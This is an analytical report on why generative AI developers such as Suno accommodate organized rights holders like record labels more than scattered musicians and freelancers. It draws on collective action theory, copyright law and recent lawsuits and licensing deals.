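# Why AI developers accommodate organized groups more than scattered ones

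## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Generative AI companies train their models on songs, books, films and news that other people made, and have paid only some of those people. In November 2025 Warner Music Group, one of the three major record companies, settled its copyright suit against Suno, which generates songs from text prompts, and became its licensing partner. Independent musicians sued Suno over the same kind of training a year after the labels did, but waited until August 2026 to learn that most of their case could go ahead, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*.

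One explanation is that Warner is an organization and the independent musicians are not. If so, the explanation should also hold outside music, for screenwriters, novelists, freelance illustrators, the workers who label training data, and the much larger public with views on how AI models should behave. Some of these people have a union or a publisher to act for them, but most do not. The contrast in music proves little by itself, though, because Warner also had more money, a more valuable catalog and a year's head start.

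### Organized and diffuse stakeholders

The word "stakeholder" comes from management theory, where Edward Freeman introduced it in 1984. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, give two senses of it. In the wide sense, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect an organization's purpose or is affected by it. In the narrow sense, it is anyone whose support the organization needs to exist. This report uses the wide sense because the narrow one assumes the answer. It counts only the people a developer cannot do without, and a developer would of course accommodate them.

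An organized stakeholder is an affected group with a body that can decide, pay, sue, sign or withhold on its behalf. Diffuse stakeholders are affected people, usually many and each with a small stake, who have no such body. Many groups fall between these extremes because they have some of the five powers but not others. Warner has all of them. A musicians' union can call a strike, but it usually cannot license recordings that a record company owns. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action have lawyers and can sue, but cannot yet bind anyone except themselves. Ajmani and colleagues mention the moderators who made more than 8,000 Reddit forums private to protest the company's data dealings with AI firms. Those moderators could withhold on a large scale, but they had no formal body to sign an agreement afterwards. Suno's users are near the diffuse extreme. The company says that more than 100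 million people have tried its product and more than 2 million pay for it. Its deal with Warner came with a paid-download system, according to the law firm CMS, and the subscribers had nobody to bargain over it for them.

Ajmani and colleagues distinguish primary stakeholders, whom a system clearly and directly affects, from secondary ones, who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one. Whether a group is primary or secondary doesn't determine whether it is organized. Hollywood's writers are secondary stakeholders on this account, but they have a union that led them in a strike. Suno's subscribers have a contract with the company but no organization.

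Organization is also easily confused with size, wealth, fame and legal rights, which often accompany it. The 100 million users are a large group without organization. The American Federation of Musicians is organized but poor next to the record companies it has sued. Fame is different too, as a 2026 lawsuit against Suno shows. The country singer Jason Isbell and three other artists sued the company for exploiting their names and likenesses. Suno replied that they could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, so they had to find more plaintiffs. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that sixteen joined, among them The Chicks and the estates of two dead musicians, and that the additions included living plaintiffs in ten more states. A national association with the right to sue for its members might have had people in those states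 from the start. Legal rights don't depend on organization either. Tony Justice, the truck driver and country singer who leads the independent musicians' suit, holds the same legal kind of copyright in his songs as Warner does in its own.

### Degrees of accommodation

Accommodation is a change in what a developer does, or a payment it makes, to meet a group's demand. To override a group is to go ahead against its known or likely wishes without consent, payment or change. Between complete override and real influence there are several stages:

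- Nothing. Suno has admitted that it took audio from YouTube to train its models, and the musicians suing it say that it should have bought licenses.
- Opt-out, where use is allowed until a person objects. A website's owner can tell OpenAI's training crawler to stay away by adding a line to a file on the site.
- Notice. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on.
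- Consultation. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for an AI model.
- Consent, or opt-in, where use is barred until a person agrees. Suno's license with the music company BMG leaves each artist and songwriter to choose whether to take part.
- Payment. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which LexisNexis describes as the largest known copyright payout in US history.
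- A share in control. Suno agreed, in settling with Warner, to shut down its original model and build a new one jointly with labels on licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026).

The order is rough. Opt-out ranks below notice because a right to object does little for someone who never learns of the use, though a person who gets notice and no way to object might reasonably disagree. Ajmani and colleagues propose a stricter order, adapted from Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ranks civic procedures by how much power they give citizens. Their ladder has three rungs: people must be informed, then consent, then have agency, meaning the capacity to shape what comes of their participation. Nobody can reach a higher rung without the lower ones. The ladder, which they combine with interviews of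 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, sets out what participation ought to be. It would fail as a description of what developers do, since they routinely skip rungs. For example, the writers in the Anthropic case were paid for copying that had already happened and that they had never agreed to.

It also matters who receives the accommodation. A record label may get payment and a say in a product while its musicians get neither, or get them only if the label passes them on.

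### The law that gives groups something to bargain with

Copyright protects original expression that someone has written down or recorded. It gives the owner the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute the work. It does not protect facts, ideas or a general style. A song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, often with different owners. Copyright also does not cover a person's name or voice, which is why Isbell and the other plaintiffs rely on state publicity laws and an Illinois law on biometric privacy. They argue that a label's license for recordings does not cover the artist's identity.

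Copying without permission is lawful in the United States if it counts as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative" (gives the material a new purpose or character); the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the market for it. Ohio State University Libraries point out that purpose and market effect played a large role in all three early rulings on AI training, and that the judges disagreed about them.

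In one of the three, Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from the Westlaw legal database to train a competing search tool. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Thomson Reuters in September 2026. It called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). This was the first US appellate ruling on the subject, but the court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The other two rulings, which Contreras (2026) summarizes in a table, came from California trial judges in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training a language model was fair use but building a general library out of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the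 judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use, but Meta won because the authors' lawyers had argued the case poorly.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement about much else. According to a March 2026 schedule on the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), motions for judgment without trial in the labels' case against Suno are not due until January 8, 2027. Warner and Suno therefore settled before any US court had ruled on whether Suno's training was legal, and their settlement reflected the value each placed on avoiding the risk of losing.

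Registration strongly affects that price. The owner of a US work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing over it. To claim statutory damages, which the law sets per infringed work and which require no proof of actual loss, the owner must generally have registered before the infringement began. These damages ordinarily start at $750 a work and reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and the independent musicians are asking for up to that maximum. Someone who registered too late has to prove actual loss or show profits that the infringer made from the copying, which could be close to nothing for one song among millions in a training set. Record companies register routinely, but a musician recording at home may not know the deadline exists. Large catalogs also have an advantage because legal fees do not shrink in proportion to the number of songs, while the damages at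 stake do. A developer could owe as much as $1.5 billion for 10,000 registered songs, but at most $1.5 million for ten.

The law's main remedy for that last problem is the class action, a single lawsuit that decides the claims of many people in the same position. A judge must first certify the class by finding that its members are too numerous to sue separately, that they share legal or factual questions, and that the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent the rest fairly. In most suits for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Members then receive notice and can leave. The result binds those who stay, and the judge has to approve any settlement. A certified class is in effect an organization that can sue and settle but cannot strike, and it lasts only as long as the case.

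Unions operate under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which requires a private employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The employer may refuse to discuss other subjects, and the union may not lawfully strike to make it bargain over them. Only the employer of the union's members has this duty, so a writers' union can bargain with a film studio about how the studio uses AI, but it cannot oblige an AI developer that employs none of its members to bargain. When the American Federation of Musicians sued over money from AI settlements, the defendants were Warner and Universal Music Group, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The Act also excludes independent contractors, and self-employed people who jointly fix their prices risk an antitrust suit. Big companies can face similar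 complaints. Suno has accused Universal and Sony of anticompetitive conduct in its answer to their lawsuit.

### Organization and its rivals

The claim to test is that when two groups have similar rights and are worth about the same to a developer, the one with an organization to act for it gets more accommodation. Axios makes a similar claim when it writes that the Suno and Udio settlements proved the labels' legal leverage, "especially when they band together." This slightly overstates how united the labels were, since the three major labels sued Suno jointly but Warner settled alone. The economist Mancur Olson's theory of why small groups organize more easily than large ones gives a reason to expect the pattern. If the claim is right, developers should accommodate a group more once it has an organization to act for it, even if neither the law nor the value of the group's work has changed.

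Developers may instead just pay the people who could beat them in court. If so, accommodation should depend on copyright registration and court rulings. A scattered group with a strong claim should do about as well per work as a company with the same claim, and a well-run union with no enforceable right against a developer should get nothing from it. The $1.5 billion settlement fits this explanation fairly well, since it followed a ruling that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use.

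Commercial value is another possible explanation. If developers pay for what improves their products, they should approach owners of valuable material without waiting for a lawsuit, and ignore organized groups that have nothing they want. BMG never sued Suno, yet it got a licensing deal and a settlement over Suno's past use of its catalog. But Suno knew that BMG could sue, so legal risk may still have influenced the deal. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says that the purpose of such deals is to build new products with the industry, and that it is wrong to see them as a way of acquiring training data. He may be sincere, but a company being sued by other labels over training data would also want people to believe this.

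The last rival explanation is that developers mainly want to avoid bad publicity. If so, famous people should do better than obscure people with equal claims, and concessions should be visible, cheap and quick to lapse when attention moves on. *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Suno offered cash grants to independent artists in June 2026, the same week that a well-known class action firm joined their lawsuit. The offer looks like public relations but could equally be a response to the legal threat, and its timing is consistent with both.

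These explanations are hard to separate because organized groups often have all three advantages. Warner has registered copyrights, a catalog that Suno wants, and press attention. Organization also helps to produce the other advantages. A company with staff registers its works on time. It can license thousands of songs in one contract, which makes them worth more to a developer than the same songs held by a thousand separate owners. So a comparison that holds legal rights and commercial value fixed will tend to understate the effect of organization, because some of that effect comes through rights and value.

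The law on fair use also depends partly on who has organized. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court hearing the suits against OpenAI that robust licensing markets for AI training exist, so the court should count lost licensing fees as harm from unlicensed training. Its brief cites deals by Universal, Warner, The New York Times and the Associated Press. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had not accepted lost training fees as harm, but the trial judge in the Ross case did consider a potential market for training data. If the argument succeeds, licenses that organized groups negotiated will have strengthened everyone else's legal claims, including those of musicians who have never been offered a license.

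Universal and Sony are a possible counterexample to the claim, because they are as organized as Warner but were still suing Suno in September 2026. However, Brody says the training data for Suno's new models includes nothing from either company, so Suno may be giving them part of what they asked for. They may also be holding out for better terms than Warner's, which a large company can afford to do but a musician with ten songs usually cannot.

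## Why small groups organize, and what that gives them against a developer

### Olson's argument

The standard account of why some groups act together and others do not is Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued, against an assumption he found throughout the social sciences, that people who share an interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, even if they are all rational and would all gain from success. The group usually wants a collective good, which no member can be stopped from enjoying once it exists. If a court rules that AI companies must pay for training data, the ruling helps illustrators who gave nothing to the lawsuit as well as those who gave money. Each illustrator therefore does best by free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others worked or paid for.

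A member will buy a collective good alone only if their own gain exceeds the entire cost. Olson wrote this condition as F > C/V, where F is the fraction of the group's gain that the member receives, C is the cost of the good, and V is the gain to the whole group.

Suppose a legal win over an AI developer is worth $300 million to a group and costs $20 million (both numbers are invented). The ratio of cost to value, C/V, is then one fifteenth. If the group is three equal record labels, each gains $100 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole case and still come out $80 million ahead. If the group is 100,000 equal freelancers, each gains $3,000, so nobody will pay $20 million to bring the case alone, even though every freelancer would come out $2,800 ahead if each contributed $200.

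A freelancer has little financial reason to send in the $200. It is a hundred-thousandth of the budget, and if it raised the chance of winning by a hundred-thousandth, it would be worth three cents to the person who sent it. It doesn't help much if the freelancers promise to pay on condition that the others do. Olson considered this scheme in a footnote. Each person can still hope to free-ride if the deal goes ahead without unanimous pledges, and anyone can hold out for a bribe if it needs every pledge.

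Olson divided groups into three types according to how badly they suffer from this problem. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost. In an intermediate group, no member does, but there are few enough of them to notice whether the others are contributing. A latent group is so large that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. The same $300 million win gives an example of each:

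| Invented group | Gain per member | Fewest members who would profit by splitting the cost | Olson's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 record labels | $100 million | 1 | Privileged |
| 30 publishers | $10 million | 3 | Intermediate |
| 100,000 freelancers | $3,000 | 6,667 | Latent |

The publishers might or might not fund the case. Three of them could do so at a profit, and each would see at once if another dropped out, so they have a reason to bargain. The 6,667 freelancers could also profit without help from the rest, but they are in a worse position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup like this has its own collective action problem, perhaps made worse by a feeling that the free-riders are getting away with something.

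Even the labels would tend to spend less than is best for them as a group. A label that gets a third of the gain will add a dollar to the legal budget only if that dollar brings the group at least three, whereas the three labels together would want to keep spending until an extra dollar brought in only one. If the labels differ in size, the largest has the most reason to pay, and the others may get the result cheaply or for nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. This problem is milder than the freelancers', and the labels can reduce it by agreeing to share costs, as the three majors did when they sued Suno jointly.

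Organizing also costs money, and more for a larger group. Olson included the costs of communicating, bargaining and running an office, some of which a group must pay before it achieves anything. Three labels could organize over a conference call. If it cost $50 to find each freelancer, explain the case and sign them up, organizing all 100,000 would add $5 million in costs, and someone would have to advance the money.

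A lawsuit is an imperfect example of a collective good, because a precedent helps everyone in the same position but damages go to the people who sued. Olson's argument therefore applies fully to the precedent but only partly to the damages. A class action changes the problem because the lawyers advance the cost and recover it from everyone's award, rather like a tax.

### How large groups organize anyway

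Many large groups do have organizations, which Olson attributed to selective incentives, meaning rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors. A union that can make membership a condition of employment does not have to persuade each worker that their dues will raise wages. Professional associations offer their members journals, insurance and referrals. On this view, a large group's lobbying power is usually a by-product of other things its organization does for members.

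Olson's best example is the American Farm Bureau Federation. In the 1910s, the US government began helping to pay for local advisers on farming methods, and many states would fund an adviser only in a county where farmers had formed an association. Members got the adviser's help first. The federation had 466,000 members by 1921. It then lobbied successfully for laws that farmers wanted, but by 1933 its membership had fallen to 163,000. Olson blamed a political backlash, which led to limits on how much the advisers could do for members alone. Farm incomes also collapsed in those years, so the dues may have become harder to afford. Still, the lobbying victories evidently did not keep members from leaving, which is what one would expect if farmers could benefit from the laws without paying dues.

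The same reasoning suggests that an association of freelance writers would attract more members by selling them health insurance or contract advice than by promising to fight AI companies. It could then fund the fight with the money left over. But such selective incentives are easier to find for people who are already well placed. Olson, in the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), points out that the unemployed cannot make membership a condition of employment and have no workplace to picket. Freelancers have work, but most of them face the same two obstacles.

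Businesses need these devices less because most industries contain few firms. Olson cited figures from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider showing that 153 of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly half the costs. Olson argued that a single industry has disproportionate power over matters of special importance to it, such as a tariff, but that business as a whole is another latent group. If he was right, the major labels should do well on music licensing, and the creative industries as a whole should do less well on AI policy.

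### The developer is organized too

Olson's theory mostly concerns one group at a time, but when a group wins something, someone else usually bears the costs. The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered both sides. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he first sketched his scheme in *Political Organizations* and developed it in a 1980 collection on regulatory agencies. Wilson asked whether a policy's benefits are concentrated on a few parties or spread over many, and asked the same about its costs. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the collection, lists the four kinds of politics that result. The government examples below come from a Stanford handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

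| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Government example | Hypothetical AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications | Developers must pay record labels for training |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | River and harbor projects | Developers may train on amateurs' work for free |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes | Developers must pay every freelancer for training |
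| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare | A small tax on all AI subscriptions pays for schools |

The leading AI developers are few and rich, so the costs of any rule that makes them pay are concentrated. Record labels seeking payment therefore face opponents about as well organized as they are, while freelancers face the same opponents with no organization of their own. Wilson called situations like the freelancers' entrepreneurial because scattered beneficiaries usually need someone, such as an ambitious politician or a campaigner, to take up their cause.

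The scheme has two weaknesses that matter for AI. In another review that DeLong cites, the legal scholar Peter Schuck objected that often nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will benefit. An illustrator who posted drawings online in 2015 had no idea that they might one day be used to train a competitor. The Princeton teaching chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* argues that politics partly determines whether costs and benefits are concentrated, so their concentration is a poor explanation of who wins. A licensing deal, for example, could pay a label one large sum or pay each musician a little. The chapter therefore keeps Wilson's four kinds of politics but sorts cases by whether supporters and opponents are organized.

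By its definition, an organized group understands its interests, can turn them into a practical program, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. The National Rifle Association meets this definition. The Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 were passionate but did not meet it, because they could not agree on a program or leaders. Future victims of gun violence cannot even begin to organize because they do not know who they are, and the same is true of the people whose work will be in next year's training data.

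This theory was developed to explain government, where unorganized people still have votes. In an appendix he added in 1971, Olson accepted that politicians may serve an unorganized group to win its votes. Developers do not stand for election. Scattered people can still influence them as customers or by persuading legislators to act, but a musician who has never paid for Suno has no subscription to cancel. Organization might therefore matter more in bargaining with a company than in politics.

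### Experience in court

A label's advantages in a legal dispute go beyond money. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter argued that experience matters too. He contrasted repeat players, such as insurance companies, with one-shotters, such as people injured in car crashes. A repeat player expects many similar disputes, so it can keep specialists on hand and write its contracts with the next dispute in mind. It can also accept losing a case now and then. It settles cases that might set a bad precedent and fights those that might set a good one. A one-shotter with a decent settlement offer has little reason to turn it down for the sake of a precedent.

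Warner expects to deal with many AI companies for many years, and the terms it accepts from one will affect what it can ask of the next. An independent musician may sue one AI company once. Developers also face these disputes repeatedly, so they are more evenly matched with a label than with a musician.

Galanter's main remedy was for one-shotters to form organizations that could act as repeat players. He mentioned trade unions and ASCAP, the American society that licenses public performances of songs for their writers and publishers. A body like ASCAP holds many small rights that would not be worth enforcing one at a time.

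It is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from experience and how much from money. In *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, Epp found a tension between these two ideas in Galanter's article, since repeat players are usually the richer side. The commentary *A Classic at 25* went further, arguing that nobody had yet shown repeat play to be important in litigation. Warner is both rich and experienced, so its settlement with Suno does not help separate the effects of money and experience. A poor organization that sues often would be a better test.

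### Three sources of leverage

#### A credible threat

A group can get something from a developer just by threatening to sue. Galanter counted a threat to use the official legal machinery as a form of litigation. But a threat influences a developer only if the group would gain by carrying it out, or has a reputation for carrying out threats even when it wouldn't gain.

Registered copyrights make a threat credible because statutory damages multiply with the number of works. Universal and Sony listed 60,202 recordings in a suit they filed against Suno in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). If they won statutory damages on all of them, the total would be:

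- at the ordinary minimum of $750 each, 60,202 × $750 = about $45 million;
- at the maximum of $150,000 each for willful infringement, 60,202 × $150,000 = about $9.03 billion.

These figures are limits rather than forecasts. A court might treat an album as one work, which would reduce the count, and somewhat different rules apply to the complaint's separate claim for recordings made before 1972. But the range shows why the threat is credible. If the case cost $20 million, as in the invented example, suing would be profitable with a 45 percent chance of winning the minimum award or a 0.25 percent chance of winning the maximum.

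Such numbers also give both sides a reason to settle. Suppose both think there is a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion award and a 90 percent chance of nothing, and a trial would cost each of them $20 million. On average, the labels would gain $80 million by going to court and the developer would lose $120 million. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both sides than a trial, so the developer has a reason to pay even though it thinks the claim will probably fail.

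The owner of one unregistered song cannot claim statutory damages or lawyers' fees for past copying, as an owner who registered in time could, which leaves little to sue for. Suno has said it trained on tens of millions of recordings. If it had used 20 million and made $200 million from the copying, an equal share would be $10 a song. Filing a federal lawsuit costs about $400, plus any lawyer's fees. The musician may have a valid claim, but the developer knows it is not worth pursuing.

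#### One signature for many works

A developer willing to pay for rights still has to find the owners, agree on a price, write the contracts and check that everyone keeps to them. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining were free, people would trade rights until each right belonged to whoever valued it most. In practice, bargaining can cost more than the right is worth.

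Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each license takes $500 of staff and lawyers' time. Licensing 60,202 recordings from 60,202 owners would then cost about $30 million before anyone received a royalty. If each recording is worth $100 to the developer, it will make no offers, even to an owner who would accept $20. If one label owned all the recordings, it could license them in a single contract worth about $6 million to the developer. Even if the negotiations cost the developer $1 million, it would gain from any price below about $5 million.

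So developers may have a reason other than fear to prefer organized groups. A deal with a label also settles old claims on every recording it covers, whereas a developer that signs up musicians one at a time can never be sure it has found them all. But this advantage depends on who holds the rights. A label can sign for the recordings it controls, but usually not for the compositions, and a trade association that owns no rights may have nothing to license, however well organized it is.

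High transaction costs also give developers an argument for taking work without permission. If finding millions of owners would be too expensive, a developer can say that no license was realistically available. That argument is weaker against a record label with a licensing department. It also weakens as soon as scattered owners form a body that can license their work, even if that body has not yet won a case.

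#### Something the developer will need later

Songs already in a model's training data give their owners limited leverage, because the owners cannot easily remove them. Owners have more leverage from what they can still offer or refuse. A developer may want new releases, better-quality files, performers' voices, or help selling its product. Suno's settlement with Warner, for example, covered both past training and a new licensed model.

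Freelancers also produce new work, and a developer might suffer badly if all of them withheld it. But each freelancer has almost no bargaining power alone, because the developer would hardly notice if only one withheld work. A boycott has the same free-rider problem as a lawsuit, and someone who breaks it may even get a better price because the others are keeping to it.

Future dealings can restrain the organized group too. A record label that expects a developer to become an important customer may not want to bankrupt it. This is one reason lawsuits between large companies so often end in partnerships. It also means the payment may be a poor measure of how strong the label's case was.

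#### Who gets managers' attention

A theory from management research describes how managers at a developer might see these sources of leverage. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood argued in 1997 that managers give priority to stakeholders who seem to have power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to make a company do something it otherwise would not. Legitimacy means that others see the claim as proper, and urgency means that the claim is time-sensitive and important to the claimant. Managers attend first to stakeholders they perceive as having all three, and that perception may be wrong.

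A label with a trial date has power, legitimacy and urgency. The freelancers may have an equally legitimate claim and a more urgent need for the money, but they lack power. Mitchell and colleagues called such people dependent stakeholders because they need somebody else to press their case. Their example was the residents of Prince William Sound in Alaska, who had to rely on the state government and the courts after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989.

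Organizing gives a group more power, and it can also add urgency by setting a deadline, such as the date of a hearing or a strike. It does less for the group's legitimacy. The theory's explanation is circular if the only evidence that a group had power is that the developer gave way. A fair test has to measure the group's power before the developer responds, for instance by counting its registered works or checking whether its contract allows it to strike.

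### How well the theory holds up

Much of the research that applies collective action theory to AI is about races between developers, according to de Neufville's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which summarizes a review he wrote with Seth Baum. The best tests of Olson's ideas about affected groups come from older work on other subjects, and they suggest several corrections to those ideas.

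#### Group size

Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that Olson was wrong about group size in most of the cases that interest sociologists. His argument works if the cost of a collective good rises with the number of people who share it. But many goods, such as a bridge or lobbying for a tax loophole, cost the same however many people benefit. For such goods, a larger group is more likely to contain someone willing and able to pay.

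They illustrated this with a computer network connection that one user in a hundred would buy for everyone. The chance of finding at least one such person is about 10 percent in a group of 10 users, about 60 percent in a group of 100, and nearly 100 percent in a group of 1,000. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that any one member would pay and n is the size of the group.

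A larger group may need fewer contributors than a smaller one. Oliver and Marwell imagined a $125 software package and users who would give $5 on average. If everyone gives $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If a few people would give much more than the rest, it takes 15 in a group of 100 but only 7 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more people willing to give a lot.

Olson acknowledged this possibility in a footnote, accepting that a large group might get a little of a cheap collective good whose cost stayed fixed, but he dismissed it as "empirically trivial". Legal precedents suggest that it is not. Other publishers also benefited from the ruling in Thomson Reuters's case against Ross Intelligence, but that did not make the case more expensive. With money, each person's stake shrinks as the group grows. In the example of the labels and freelancers, the group's gain stays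 at $300 million however many people share it. Olson's prediction should therefore fit payments better than precedents.

The example also unrealistically makes every freelancer identical. If one of the 100,000 were a bestselling novelist with $25 million at stake, that person would pay for the case alone, and the group would be privileged despite its size. Oliver and Marwell concluded that collective action depends on a minority with unusual resources or interest whose members can find each other. They agreed with Olson that usually nothing happens when everyone's stake is equally small. Group size is therefore a poor predictor of which groups AI developers accommodate. A better one is whether a group has a few members who can afford to act and are in contact with one another.

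#### Groups that organize themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that ordinary people cooperate more than Olson expected. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. The lasting ones tended to have clear boundaries, rules that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small. People also cooperate in laboratory experiments where they can keep money or give it to a common pot. They typically begin by giving about half, though they give less in later rounds if they see others free-riding.

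Ostrom's communities had between about 50 and 15,000 members who depended heavily on the shared resource. Villagers can see who has taken too much water, but freelance illustrators are scattered across the world, have no agreed boundary between members and outsiders, and cannot see who has sold work to an AI company. Her findings give some hope for smaller groups, such as the translators of one language or the artists on one website, who might know each other well enough to enforce a boycott, but less for all freelancers or all users of a chatbot.

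#### Scattered groups that win

Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) is a more direct challenge. Trumbull studied policy on matters such as consumer credit, farming and medicines in several rich countries and found that weakly organized interests, including those of consumers, often prevailed. He argued that their weakness helps them because people know that scattered groups struggle to organize. A policy that serves such a group therefore seems to be in the public interest, while a demand from a small industry seems selfish. As a result, activists, officials and companies form what he called legitimacy coalitions around a diffuse interest.

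Trumbull's scattered groups have enough of what Mitchell and colleagues call legitimacy to attract allies who have power. Something similar could happen with AI. A record label that says it is defending struggling musicians will probably get more sympathy than one defending its profits, and it may have to help those musicians to keep the claim believable. But allies choose which of a scattered group's demands to support. A label would gladly join musicians in demanding payment for training, but would have much less reason to support their demand for a larger share of that payment.

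Most of Trumbull's evidence concerns governments, which have to justify their decisions to voters, whereas a company can settle in private. Scattered groups should therefore do better against developers through legislation and public campaigns than through negotiation.

#### Statistical evidence from American politics

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure the influence of organized groups. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income opinion seemed to matter when considered alone, but it had almost no effect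 once all three were included, while affluent people and interest groups each had a substantial one. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups.

Critics have questioned how much the study proves. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that its statistical method would tend to underestimate the influence of middle-income people even if they had a lot of it. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a much smaller gap than the original result suggests. Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only when the rich agree with them are getting it by coincidence.

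The criticisms mostly concern the comparison between rich and middle-income individuals, so they weaken the finding on interest groups less. But that finding is also limited, because interest groups choose which issues to fight over and may prefer those they can win. Business groups also had stronger results than unions and other mass-membership groups, which suggests that organization alone is not enough, since those groups are organized too.

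If record labels and independent musicians both want payment when their music is used to train AI, and a developer starts to pay everyone, an observer cannot tell whether the musicians had any influence or merely benefited from the labels' influence. Only cases where labels and musicians want different things can show this, such as when a label is willing to license a catalog to an AI company and the musicians in it would rather stay out.

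## Record labels and independent musicians against AI music generators

Suno and its rival Udio train models on recordings and sell the songs the models generate. Almost every kind of music rights holder has made a claim against one or both of them, from the three major labels to a man in Iowa with four songs. The claims concern much the same conduct, so differences in the companies' responses must have another cause.

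### The major labels' suits and settlements

In June 2024, two months after Udio's public launch, the labels' trade association coordinated two lawsuits by Universal, Sony and Warner, one against Suno in Boston and one against Udio in New York. The labels accused both companies of "mass infringement."

Universal and Udio settled first, in October 2025, sixteen months into the case. Udio agreed to pay compensation and licensed Universal's recordings and compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* (2025). The two companies planned a subscription service for 2026, and until then Udio would keep its users' songs in a "walled garden" on its own site. The announcement gave no figure for the compensation.

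Warner settled with Udio in November 2025 and with Suno about a week later. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno* (2025) reports that Suno promised to replace its old models with licensed ones, stop downloads of songs made on its free tier, and cap downloads for paying users. Artists and songwriters would choose whether new AI songs could use their names, voices and compositions. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner, which makes it even harder to work out what Suno paid to settle the copyright claims. Tech Times reported that the musicians' union is suing Warner and Universal over the settlement money.

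Suno's subscribers bore some of the burden of these terms. Since September 3, 2026, a subscriber has had to use one of a limited number of monthly downloads on a song before releasing or selling it.

Two more companies got deals from Suno without suing. BMG's, in August 2026, covered both its recordings and its compositions. Believe, a French company that distributes music for independent artists and labels, followed on September 8 together with TuneCore, its service for musicians who release their own work. Believe and TuneCore had announced earlier in the year that they would not distribute songs made with Suno's models. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (2026) that "many candid conversations" had resolved the disagreement. Under the deal, musicians can choose to take part in new Suno products and earn money from them, and songs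 made with Suno's new model become eligible for distribution. Shulman said that Suno's users had long wanted this. Believe and TuneCore could therefore put pressure on Suno by refusing to distribute its users' songs, without relying on copyright.

### What changed in Suno's new models

Suno launched its v6 models on September 9, 2026 and retired the earlier ones the same day. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) quotes Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, who said the company trained v6 from scratch on different data, a combination of music licensed from partners and data from users. Suno says the user data consists of users' preferences between the two versions the site generates of each song, not audio they uploaded.

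If Brody is right that v6 uses nothing from Universal or Sony, Suno has made a real change. But the two companies argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). No court has yet decided who is right.

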